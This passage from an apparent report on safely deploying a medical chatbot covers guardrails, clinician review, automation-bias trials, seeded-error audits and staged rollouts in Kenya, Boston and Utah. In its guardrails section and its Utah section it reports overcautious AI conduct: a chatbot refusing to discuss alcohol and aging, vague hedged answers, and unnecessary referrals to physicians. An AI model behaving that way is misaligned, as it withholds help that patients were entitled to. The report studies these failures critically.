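The comparison with clinicians favors g-AMIE because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google, warn against reading the results as a measure of clinicians' real ability. The actors followed scripts and communicated only by text. The trial tested the whole system at once, so it can't show how many lapses the checking agent caught. A ban on advice is only an indirect safety measure. It prevents the patient from acting on an unreviewed diagnosis,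 but it doesn't catch a warning sign that nobody asked about.

### What guardrails cost

A refusal can leave a patient worse off than an imperfect answer. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports on interviews about refusals in mental-health conversations. When one person was talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Users and clinicians wanted the chatbot to ask what the person meant before refusing.

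Vague answers are harder to spot because they look cautious, but a patient who wants to stop a heart medicine may take one as permission. *MedPRESS* (2026) tested how models respond when a patient presses them to endorse an unsafe belief. Llama 3.3 70B agreed in 34.7% of its answers, a fairly low rate, but another 36.3% were too ambiguous to count as agreement or correction. GPT-5.4 Mini agreed in 21.9% and was ambiguous in only 3.5%, so a model can be safer without being vague.

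Guardrails that rewrite answers can push them in this direction. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system whose checking agents score and revise drafts. In one example, a person who is always thirsty suspects diabetes. The first draft says that type 2 diabetes is most likely and advises checking blood sugar at once. The revised answer opens more accurately, explaining that thirst can have several causes, such as dehydration. But a revision that lost the advice to test would be more dangerous than the draft. The full system released 99.5% of 200 test answers, though its own risk scores decided which ones qualified. The clinic should therefore have people grade answers both before and after a rewrite.

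Delay matters most for the patients the guardrail is meant to protect. Under g-AMIE's arrangement, a young man with ketoacidosis would get no advice until a physician opened his case. The clinic would need an exception that lets the system tell him to go to hospital immediately if his symptoms match a red-flag rule.

The opposite failure is sending people to hospital unnecessarily. A guardrail that answered each of its 3,000 false alarms about A with "go to the emergency department" would do this to about eight people a day. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice, also points to alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings after too many false ones.

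The severity weight from the start of the evaluation can show whether a guardrail is worth these costs. It does more good than harm if

(severe errors stopped) × w > (false alarms) × (harm of one false alarm)

With a weight of 24 and the rates in the first table, the check on A does more good than harm as long as a false alarm does less than about 0.7 times the harm of a mild error. For B, the limit is about 0.07, because the check stops a tenth as many severe errors but raises the same number of false alarms. If a false alarm means a short wait for a nurse, its harm might fall between these limits, so a check that makes A safer could leave B's patients slightly worse off.

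## Using human review and measuring how many errors it stops

Guardrails will miss some severe errors, so the clinic may also want a nurse or doctor to approve answers before patients read them. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, updated its guidance on yearly wellness visits in November 2026 to let AI reconcile medication lists and draft a prevention plan, as long as a clinician reviews the results. Such a review may help settle who is legally responsible for an answer, but it protects the patient only if the reviewer notices a dangerous answer and corrects it. When researchers have planted errors to test this, clinicians have missed many of them.

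### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

A reviewer needs enough time to read the answer properly, the relevant facts about the patient, the medical knowledge to see what is wrong, and a reason to look closely. If any of these is missing, the error will probably get through:

P(catch) = P(enough time) × P(right facts) × P(enough knowledge) × P(doubt)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A reviewer with an 80% chance of meeting each condition catches only about 41% of errors.

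Reviewers have little time because clinics usually introduce AI drafts to save time. A 250-word answer takes about a minute to read, and checking it against the patient's record takes longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI-drafted replies were generally longer than clinicians' own and did not consistently save time in live pilots. Correcting drafts also takes time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. A reviewer who is expected to work faster than before has to skip some of the checking.

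Reviewers may not have the facts they need to catch an error. If a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee and doesn't mention taking warfarin, a "yes" looks fine to a reviewer who hasn't opened the medication list. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, also says that clinicians act as the "final filter" for AI output, often with limited insight into why the AI reached its conclusion.

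Reviewers who don't know a subject well tend to judge an answer by whether it sounds organised and confident. This makes a language model's errors especially hard for them to catch, because it writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A specialist might spot the wrong drug at once, but the clinic's reviewers will mostly be generalists.

When errors are rare, reviewers have little reason to doubt the answers they read. If a guardrail stops 80 of A's 100 severe errors a year, the remaining 20 are spread over 100,000 answers. A nurse who reads 100 answers a day would see one about every ten weeks. With B and the same guardrail, it would be one every two years. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture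 in 100 did. Reading medical advice is a different task, but reviewers are unlikely to be more alert to errors that are far rarer than those tools.

Omissions are difficult in all four respects. To notice that an answer about a headache leaves out sudden onset, the reviewer has to work out what a complete answer would contain, which takes nearly as long as writing one. Wu and colleagues write that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks identical to a comprehensive one.

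### Trials that planted errors in the advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how well doctors resist bad advice in a randomized trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary medical resources. The investigators gave half the physicians six unaltered recommendations and gave the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

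One case involved a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies that point to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. According to Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, the altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test result that appeared nowhere in the case. A physician could have caught this by looking for the test result in the case notes.

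Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error if, as seems likely, they include the three cases where the second group also had sound advice. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, its accuracy on the flawed ones was

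2 × 76.1% − 90.5% ≈ 62%

or about 29 points lower than with sound advice. Not everybody read the advice, either. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably nearer 40 points.

The trial shows that bad advice misleads trained physicians, but it doesn't give the clinic a catch rate, because the investigators scored the physicians' reasoning on cases without counting how many planted errors they noticed. The physicians also had more than 12 minutes per case, which a nurse with a queue of messages doesn't have. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none. Bihorac points out that it also can't show how much the training helped, because everyone took the course.

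An older experiment did include a baseline without AI. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided accuracy. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. That model read images and didn't write text, but the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation will make clinicians question a model's output.

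A more direct warning may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases. ChatGPT-5.1 provided advice on the cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The software averaged the ratings from three models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

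The interval is wide, and because the trial tested both cues together, the case-specific light may not account for the whole effect. The light can help only when the other models detect the error. If all three make the same mistake, as teams of three models did on about 6% of questions in the radiology tests by Wind and colleagues, the reviewer sees a green light next to dangerous advice. The clinic could reduce this risk by showing a warning when the models disagree and nothing when they agree.

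### Doctors reviewing drafted replies to patients

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, the experiment closest to the clinic's situation. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the investigators checked whether the errors remained.

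On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four flawed drafts. For each draft, at least 13 doctors missed the problem, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any changes, or seven to nine doctors per draft. In total, 13 to 15 doctors per draft left the error in place, so between four and eight must have edited the draft without fixing the error. A clinic that counts edits as evidence of careful review would have included these edits.

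The doctors' opinions of the drafts did not show whether the drafts were safe. In the same study, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The catch rate of one third is rough because it comes from 20 doctors and only four errors, and different errors could easily have given a different result. The doctors also knew that no real patient was waiting, which might have made them less careful. But 22% of the drafts had errors, about 1,100 times the rate of severe errors that would remain in A's answers after the guardrail. Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors when almost every draft they see is good.

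### The good advice that doctors leave out

A reviewer can also make a good answer worse. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in a randomized study with 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases: two using internet search and medical references but no AI tools, two using a chat window with GPT-5.4, and two using anything they liked. The order varied between physicians. The automatic grader scored all 606 plans against the same lists of actions it had used for the models.

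Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. Part of the reason is that they didn't use the assistant much. Only 72 of the 101 ever sent it a message, and those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case. Longer conversations didn't lead to better plans. Plans written with AI were better than the rest by a wider margin than the randomized comparison showed, but physicians chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

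More worryingly, the transcripts show that physicians often left appropriate actions out of their plans after the assistant had suggested them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the assistant, which means each had thought of useful actions that the other missed.

Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a busy doctor may not write down follow-up advice that seems obvious, and the strict grader would count it as missing. The physicians' results are also severity-weighted scores, which don't show whether the physicians or the models made fewer severe errors. But a doctor who drops a sound suggestion from a plan could also delete a sound warning from a draft. In the test of g-AMIE, physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse more than three times as often as they made it better.

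Deleted advice is especially hard to detect afterwards. A reviewer who shortens a long reply about back pain may cut the warning about numbness around the groin and loss of bladder control, which can be signs of pressure on the spinal nerves that needs emergency surgery. The assistant was right to include the warning, and the shorter message is probably easier to read.

### Two opinions that share a mistake

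An article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Seugling summarises, argues that the reasoning errors of a doctor and a chatbot add up instead of cancelling out. People often defend human review on the opposite assumption, that each will catch the other's mistakes.

This can start with the doctor's question. A doctor who suspects acid reflux in a patient with chest pain may ask the chatbot how to treat reflux, without mentioning that the pain comes on when the patient climbs stairs. The chatbot gives a good answer about reflux but doesn't mention angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The doctor then becomes more confident in a diagnosis that nobody has checked.

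If the doctor and the assistant are each wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1%. If the assistant repeats half of the doctor's mistakes, both are wrong in 5%, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. The same problem arises when a reviewer reads the assistant's answer before forming an opinion and adopts its mistakes.

In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms the two together. Medical Economics quotes them as saying that having humans correct AI errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". According to epocrates, they expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030, although payment, regulation and liability are still based on having a clinician supervise.

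The essay is right that a weaker reviewer can spoil a stronger system's work, and the NOHARM physicians' discarded suggestions are consistent with this. But a system that is better on average can still be worse than its reviewer on some cases. A nurse who would answer most questions worse than A may still recognise that someone with crushing chest pain shouldn't wait until morning. Whether the nurse should review A's answers depends on how many severe errors nurses remove and how many they add, which can't be inferred from average performance.

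### The residual risk for assistant A

With a guardrail and a reviewer, the number of severe errors that reach patients in a year is

severe errors × (1 − guardrail's catch rate) × (1 − reviewer's catch rate) + new severe errors from reviewers

The reviewer's catch rate has to apply to the errors that got past the guardrail. If a guardrail stops 80 of A's 100 severe errors, 20 remain. A reviewer who catches 60% of those leaves 8, while one who catches 20% leaves 16.

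The same reviewer could have both catch rates, because errors that a guardrail misses are often harder for people to spot too. Suppose 80 of A's errors are easy to spot and 20 are hard. The guardrail stops all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, and the reviewer catches 70% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's severe errors in a year | 80 | 20 | 100 |
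| Caught by the reviewer working alone | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Stopped by the guardrail | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Left after both | 0 | 16 | 16 |

A clinic that tested the reviewer on all of A's errors would measure a catch rate of 60% and expect 8 errors to reach patients, but the true number would be 16. The overlap could be even greater for omissions. The check in the earlier example, which catches 85% of dangerous statements but only 25% of omissions, lets through 63 of A's severe errors, 60 of them omissions.

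Reviewers' own errors can outweigh the benefit of review. Nearly all of the 100,000 answers they review each year are already sound, so if they turn one sound answer in 10,000 into a severe error, they add about 10 severe errors a year.

| | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors left by the guardrail | 20 | 20 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 12 | 4 |
| Added by the reviewer | 10 | 10 |
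| Severe errors that reach patients | 18 | 26 |

The better reviewer barely improves on the guardrail alone, and the weaker one makes A more dangerous. The better reviewer helps only if they add fewer than one severe error per 8,300 answers, and the weaker one only if they add fewer than one per 25,000. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate, which could well be lower because most edits concern tone or length.

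Review also prevents fewer severe errors for B, because only 2 a year get past the same guardrail. To get down to 2 a year, A would need a reviewer who catches 90% of the severe errors its guardrail misses, and no reviewer in the experiments described here comes close to that rate. A clinic that prefers A for its better ordinary answers therefore can't rely on human review to make it as safe as B.

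### Ways to organise review

The clinic has to decide which answers reviewers read and what they see as they read. Reading every answer leaves less attention for each one and risks a mistaken edit to every good answer. At two minutes each, reviewing 100,000 answers a year would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the working time of two full-time nurses.

The same nurses could review only answers about possible emergencies and high-risk medicines, and spend ten minutes on each. In the earlier stress test, these topics made up 6% of questions but accounted for about 90 of A's 100 severe errors. If the guardrail stops 80% of the errors in each group, 18 of the remaining 20 are in the 6,000 answers on these topics. Reviewers would then find a severe error once in about 330 answers instead of once in 5,000.

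This works only if the software recognises high-risk questions. The assistant shouldn't select them, because if it misclassifies an asthma attack as routine, it also won't refer the case to a nurse. Its confidence doesn't help identify them either, since the chatbots gave confident answers even when they missed psychiatric emergencies. Fixed rules applied to the patient's message and medication list are a better filter, and the clinic should test how many dangerous cases the rules miss.

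A random audit of answers that patients have already received can measure milder errors, find faults that affect many patients, and check the answers that the high-risk filter let through. It is less useful for detecting rare severe errors. If doctors audit 2% of A's answers, they will read 2,000 a year and probably find no severe errors, since at a rate of 1 in 5,000 they would expect 0.4. By the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with 150 severe errors a year across all of A's answers. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move towards auditing because checking every answer is neither scalable nor sustainable for clinicians.

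For the most dangerous questions, the clinic can have a clinician assess the case independently. The clinician reads the patient's message and record, then writes down the urgency and the main actions before seeing the assistant's answer. The software compares the two assessments, and another clinician settles any serious disagreement. This avoids the automation bias seen in the trials, because the first clinician hasn't seen any advice to follow. It also helps reveal omissions, because the clinician may list an action that the assistant left out. Having a second nurse check the first nurse's approval doesn't achieve this, because the second nurse sees the same text and has even less reason to doubt it.

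The table compares these arrangements for A, starting from the 20 severe errors that remain after the guardrail. It assumes that reviewers catch 20% of severe errors when they read everything quickly, 50% when they read high-risk answers slowly, and 70% with independent opinions. It also assumes that they add one severe error per 10,000 answers reviewed before sending. The catch rates are guesses that the clinic should replace with its own results.

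| Arrangement | Answers reviewed | Staff hours a year | Severe errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Every answer, 2 minutes each | 100,000 | 3,300 | 26 |
| High-risk answers, 10 minutes each | 6,000 | 1,000 | about 12 |
| Audit of 2% after sending, 10 minutes each | 2,000 | 330 | 20 |
| Independent opinions on high-risk answers, 15 minutes each | 6,000 | 1,500 | 8 |

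This clinic could sensibly get independent opinions on high-risk questions and do a small audit of the rest. Any answer that tells a patient to seek emergency care should still go out immediately and be reviewed afterwards.

The clinic can also limit the harm that reviewers do. A nurse might be allowed to add a warning or raise the urgency alone, but need a colleague's agreement to delete a warning or lower the urgency. This rule leads to some extra over-triage because it makes overcautious mistakes easier. The software could also mark the warnings in each draft so that nobody deletes one while editing the wording.

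### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

Once the assistant is in use, the clinic can measure its reviewers by seeding, which means mixing drafts with known errors into their normal work. Airport security does something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The reviewer's catch rate is then

catch rate = (seeded errors corrected) ÷ (seeded errors reviewed)

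Doctors can make the seeds from old messages by adding one severe error to a good answer, such as a deleted warning or a wrong dose. They should then run each seed through the guardrail and use only those that pass, because reviewers never see answers the guardrail blocks. The mix of errors should also match what gets through in practice. If most of those errors are omissions, a set of tenfold overdoses will greatly overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

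Seeded replies are dangerous, so the software has to block every one from reaching a patient, even after a reviewer approves it, and keep the invented case out of real medical records. Reviewers should know that the clinic uses seeds, but not which drafts are seeds or when they will appear.

A planted error counts as caught only if the final message is safe. In the patient-message simulation, several doctors edited each flawed draft but left the error in, so counting edited drafts would have overstated how many errors were caught. Someone who doesn't know which reviewer handled the message should judge whether it is safe, using the clinic's written list of severe outcomes.

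A test with 100 seeds is precise enough to be useful. If reviewers correct 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate is about 40% to 60%. This assumes the results are independent, which they won't be entirely, because a nurse who misses one deleted warning will probably miss others. The clinic should spread the seeds over many reviewers and kinds of error, and calculate the interval from the effective sample size if the results cluster.

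Seeding also affects the catch rate it measures. If the clinic adds 100 seeds a year to the 6,000 high-risk answers, dangerous drafts go from about 1 in 330 to 1 in 50. Reviewers who meet an error every week or two are likely to stay more alert, which is good for patients, but the measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues. Telling reviewers about each missed seed soon afterwards could also help, as long as managers don't punish them for the results. Reviewers who fear punishment might start flagging everything.

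The clinic should also seed correct answers to measure how often reviewers introduce errors. It can't show directly that reviewers spoil fewer than one answer in 10,000, because that would take 30,000 correct seeds, but it can concentrate on the answers where a bad edit would be most dangerous. If reviewers handle 300 correct emergency answers and never lower the urgency or delete the key warning, the upper bound on the rate of those errors is 1%. With 1,000 possible emergencies a year, that could still mean up to 10 harmful edits, which is another reason to require a colleague's agreement before anyone lowers the urgency.

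### When review is too weak to count

The clinic should not lower its estimate of residual risk to account for human review until it has measured the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers' job titles, training and confidence aren't substitutes for that measurement. The physicians in Pakistan had completed a course on evaluating AI, and most of the doctors in the message simulation considered the drafts safe.

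The clinic should use the low end of the confidence interval for the share of errors that reviewers correct. If reviewers of high-risk answers correct 50 of 100 seeded errors, the clinic can count on them to stop about 40% of the 18 severe errors in that group, or 7 a year, instead of 9. It should then subtract the new errors that reviewers might plausibly add. If nothing is left, the clinic shouldn't count review as protection against severe errors, though it may keep review for other reasons, such as correcting small mistakes or reassuring patients.

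A clinic can find some failures of human review without seeding errors. If the software's records show that nurses usually approve a 250-word answer in ten seconds, they aren't reading it. Review also fails when reviewers can't open the patient's record or have no authority to hold back an answer. The clinic can fix these problems with little effort, and should do so before it spends time on seeding.

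A catch rate also goes out of date. A new version of the assistant may make different errors, and a better guardrail leaves errors that are harder to spot, so the reviewers' catch rate can fall even though their skill hasn't changed. The rate depends on staffing too, so one measured on a quiet Tuesday afternoon is a poor guide to a Sunday night when one nurse has 60 messages waiting. The clinic should place seeds in its busiest shifts and report those results separately.

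## Moving from supervised trials to routine use

Once the clinic has set up its guardrails and reviewers, it can start using the assistant with real patients. It should introduce the assistant in stages, because tests before release can't rule out rare severe errors. For each stage, the clinic should write down in advance which results would let it move to the next stage and which would require it to return to an earlier one.

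| Stage | What happens to the assistant's answers | Go on if | Pause or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Software stores them, and nurses answer patients as usual | Severe errors are no more common than in earlier tests, and the software copes with full traffic | Doctors find a new kind of severe error |
| Supervised use | A clinician approves each answer before the patient reads it | Reviewers catch enough seeded errors, even in busy shifts, to keep residual risk within the limit | A severe error gets past a reviewer |
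| Limited release | Answers on low-risk topics go out at once, and clinicians check them within a day | Checks and follow-up calls find no severe errors in a number of answers fixed in advance | A severe error reaches a patient, or the high-risk filter misses an emergency |
| Routine use | Most answers go out at once, and clinicians check a sample | Monitoring stays within the limit | The number of severe errors crosses a stopping line |

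No single stage is long enough to prove that the assistant is safe. Five weeks of silent running would cover about 10,000 messages, of which about 600 would concern possible emergencies or high-risk medicines. If doctors graded the answers to those 600 and found no severe errors, the true rate on such questions could still be 1 in 200, or 30 severe errors a year.

### Silent running at Penda Health

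Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red alert. Red means a possible safety problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In an early audit of 100 cases, Penda's quality team rated none of the 99 usable outputs as harmful, which is compatible with a true rate of harmful outputs of up to 3%.

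In January 2025, Penda gave a redesigned version of the tool to a random half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, analysing every visit and storing its alerts without showing them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits in the two groups. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians could see the alerts rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with visible alerts. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

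The early audit had found many cases where clinicians didn't follow correct advice, and shadow mode let Penda measure this problem in the new version. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left red ones unresolved almost as often as clinicians who couldn't. After coaching and software repairs, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed near 40% for those who couldn't. Penda also found that the tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once.

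Silent running also raises an ethical problem, because the tool may be right when the clinician is wrong. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the hidden tool had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen also died in the group assigned visible alerts. The tool had recommended oxygen, but its alerts were not yet reliably visible, and Penda doesn't know whether the clinician saw them. The clinic should have a doctor read any silent emergency alert within minutes and step in if the nurse has missed something. The software can record the nurse's decision before the doctor steps in, so the clinic can still compare it with the tool's advice.

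### The randomized trial in Kenya

Better notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients, so Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial in Penda's clinics with patient outcomes as the main measure. They randomized 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients, as reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the group without it.

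Patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial didn't show that the tool improves outcomes, though a modest benefit is possible.

Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 27 hospital stays and six deaths to the tool. Fourteen patients with the tool died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 without it. The confidence interval runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but they warn later that the trial couldn't detect rare severe harm. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded people who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a mistake would be most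 dangerous.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The earlier audit covered a different version and all kinds of output, but its small sample alone could explain why it found nothing harmful. If 1.1% of outputs are unsafe, a sample of 99 has a one in three chance of containing no unsafe outputs.

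Clinicians were supposed to catch bad advice, but the panel considered their decision to follow or reject the advice justified in only 28% of these cases. Since most of the advice was good, in many of the unjustified decisions the clinician probably didn't follow it fully.

### Supervised use and rules for stopping

Google tested AMIE, the system from which it developed g-AMIE, with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 conversations between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary.

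A physician watched every conversation live and had instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or others;
- serious distress caused by the chat;
- a potential for clinical harm;
- a request from the patient to end the session.

The team also planned to pause after the first ten patients so that staff could read all the transcripts before recruiting anyone else. Stopping a conversation protects only the patient in it, so the clinic also needs a rule for pausing the trial to protect later patients.

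The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations, but by the rule of three, up to 3% of such conversations could still need stopping. They stepped in with remarks three times, once to ask further questions to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct the date of an operation. The two remarks about emergencies deserve attention because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. The clinic should count every correction by a supervisor, since counting only stopped conversations would have missed all three.

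AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as those of the clinic's own clinicians, though they found the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper. These results measure quality, and the study had no comparison group for patient harm. It also excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

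In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients, and compared the two versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check for common conditions. This design gives evaluators better evidence than a transcript because a physician who has examined the patient can notice a symptom missing from the notes.

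### Reducing review in Utah

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic has an explicit plan for reducing human review. The system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. In phase one, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In phase three, physicians check only a random sample. The system has to show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins.

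Published accounts differ on the numbers. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reports that phase one covers the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead gives 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by checks on about 10%. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class gives that bound for every class, while 250 patients in total might include only a few who take psychiatric drugs. Once physicians check only 10% of renewals, about 90% of the dangerous ones will go unreviewed.

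Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

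The 97% is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one physician had doubts. A safety evaluator would look first at the 9%. The physicians relied on information the system had collected, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. Since they were reviewing its recommendations, automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides note that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. That is reassuring about ordinary judgement, but physicians who often agree can still differ on the few dangerous cases.

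The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomes caution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it. The state's approach is better, because a change that removes unnecessary referrals may also remove necessary ones.

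The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, arguing that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every case. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised the limited evidence before launch and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent review and removed one drug from the list. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so it had produced no evidence about renewals without prior review.

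### Which studies could detect severe harm

None of these studies was large enough to detect severe harm at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Only the Kenyan trial systematically followed patients to count deaths and hospital stays in both groups.

| Study | Size | Main measures | Severe harm it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda rollout | About 20,600 visits with visible alerts | Ratings of notes, patients' reports | Harm that staff noticed and reported |
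| Penda trial | 4,693 patients analysed with the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | A large rise in deaths and hospital stays |
| AMIE in Boston | 100 conversations | Safety stops, quality, diagnosis | Dangers present in at least 3% of conversations |
| Doctronic, phase one | First five months | Agreement with physicians | Harm that patients or the company reported |

### Finding rare errors in routine use

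Incident reports are the cheapest form of monitoring, but they miss most errors. A report requires someone to notice the harm, connect it with the assistant's answer and take the trouble to report it:

share reported = P(noticed) × P(connected to the answer) × P(reported)

If these chances are 50%, 30% and 40%, only 6% of injuries lead to a report. A severe error that injures nobody usually leads to no report. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report any adverse outcome of which it "becomes aware", which excludes cases where a patient goes to hospital and never tells Doctronic. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents after about three months, but that result could also omit incidents Doctronic never learned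 about.

Penda's two studies suggest that the number of safety events a clinic finds depends heavily on how it looks for them. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, which covered almost 40,000 visits. The trial, which followed up its patients, recorded 33 deaths and hospital stays among 9,691 people, about 11 times the rate. The counts are not directly comparable, because the 33 include illnesses that no clinician could have prevented, and the staff reports include near misses. Still, a clinic that relied only on staff reports could miss many serious events. It should call a sample of patients after a week and, where privacy law allows, check hospital records for patients who needed emergency care soon after the assistant gave an answer.

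Audits find more severe errors if they focus on risky cases. A random audit of 2,000 answers would probably find none of the 20 severe errors a year that remain after A's guardrail. But about 18 of them are in the 6,000 high-risk answers, so an audit of 1,500 of those and 500 of the other 94,000 would find 4 or 5. To estimate the yearly total, the clinic multiplies each error in the high-risk group by 4 (6,000 ÷ 1,500) and each error in the other group by 188 (94,000 ÷ 500). If the audit finds even one error in the second group, that error will dominate the estimate, so the clinic should check more ordinary answers before relying on the total.

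Automatic flags can direct doctors to other suspicious cases, such as those where a patient writes back within two days feeling worse, a nurse reverses the advice, or a second model gives different advice. But unflagged cases still need checking. In Penda's rollout, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red treatment alert, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green one. Most of these errors were probably not severe, but they show that a green alert doesn't prove the care was good.

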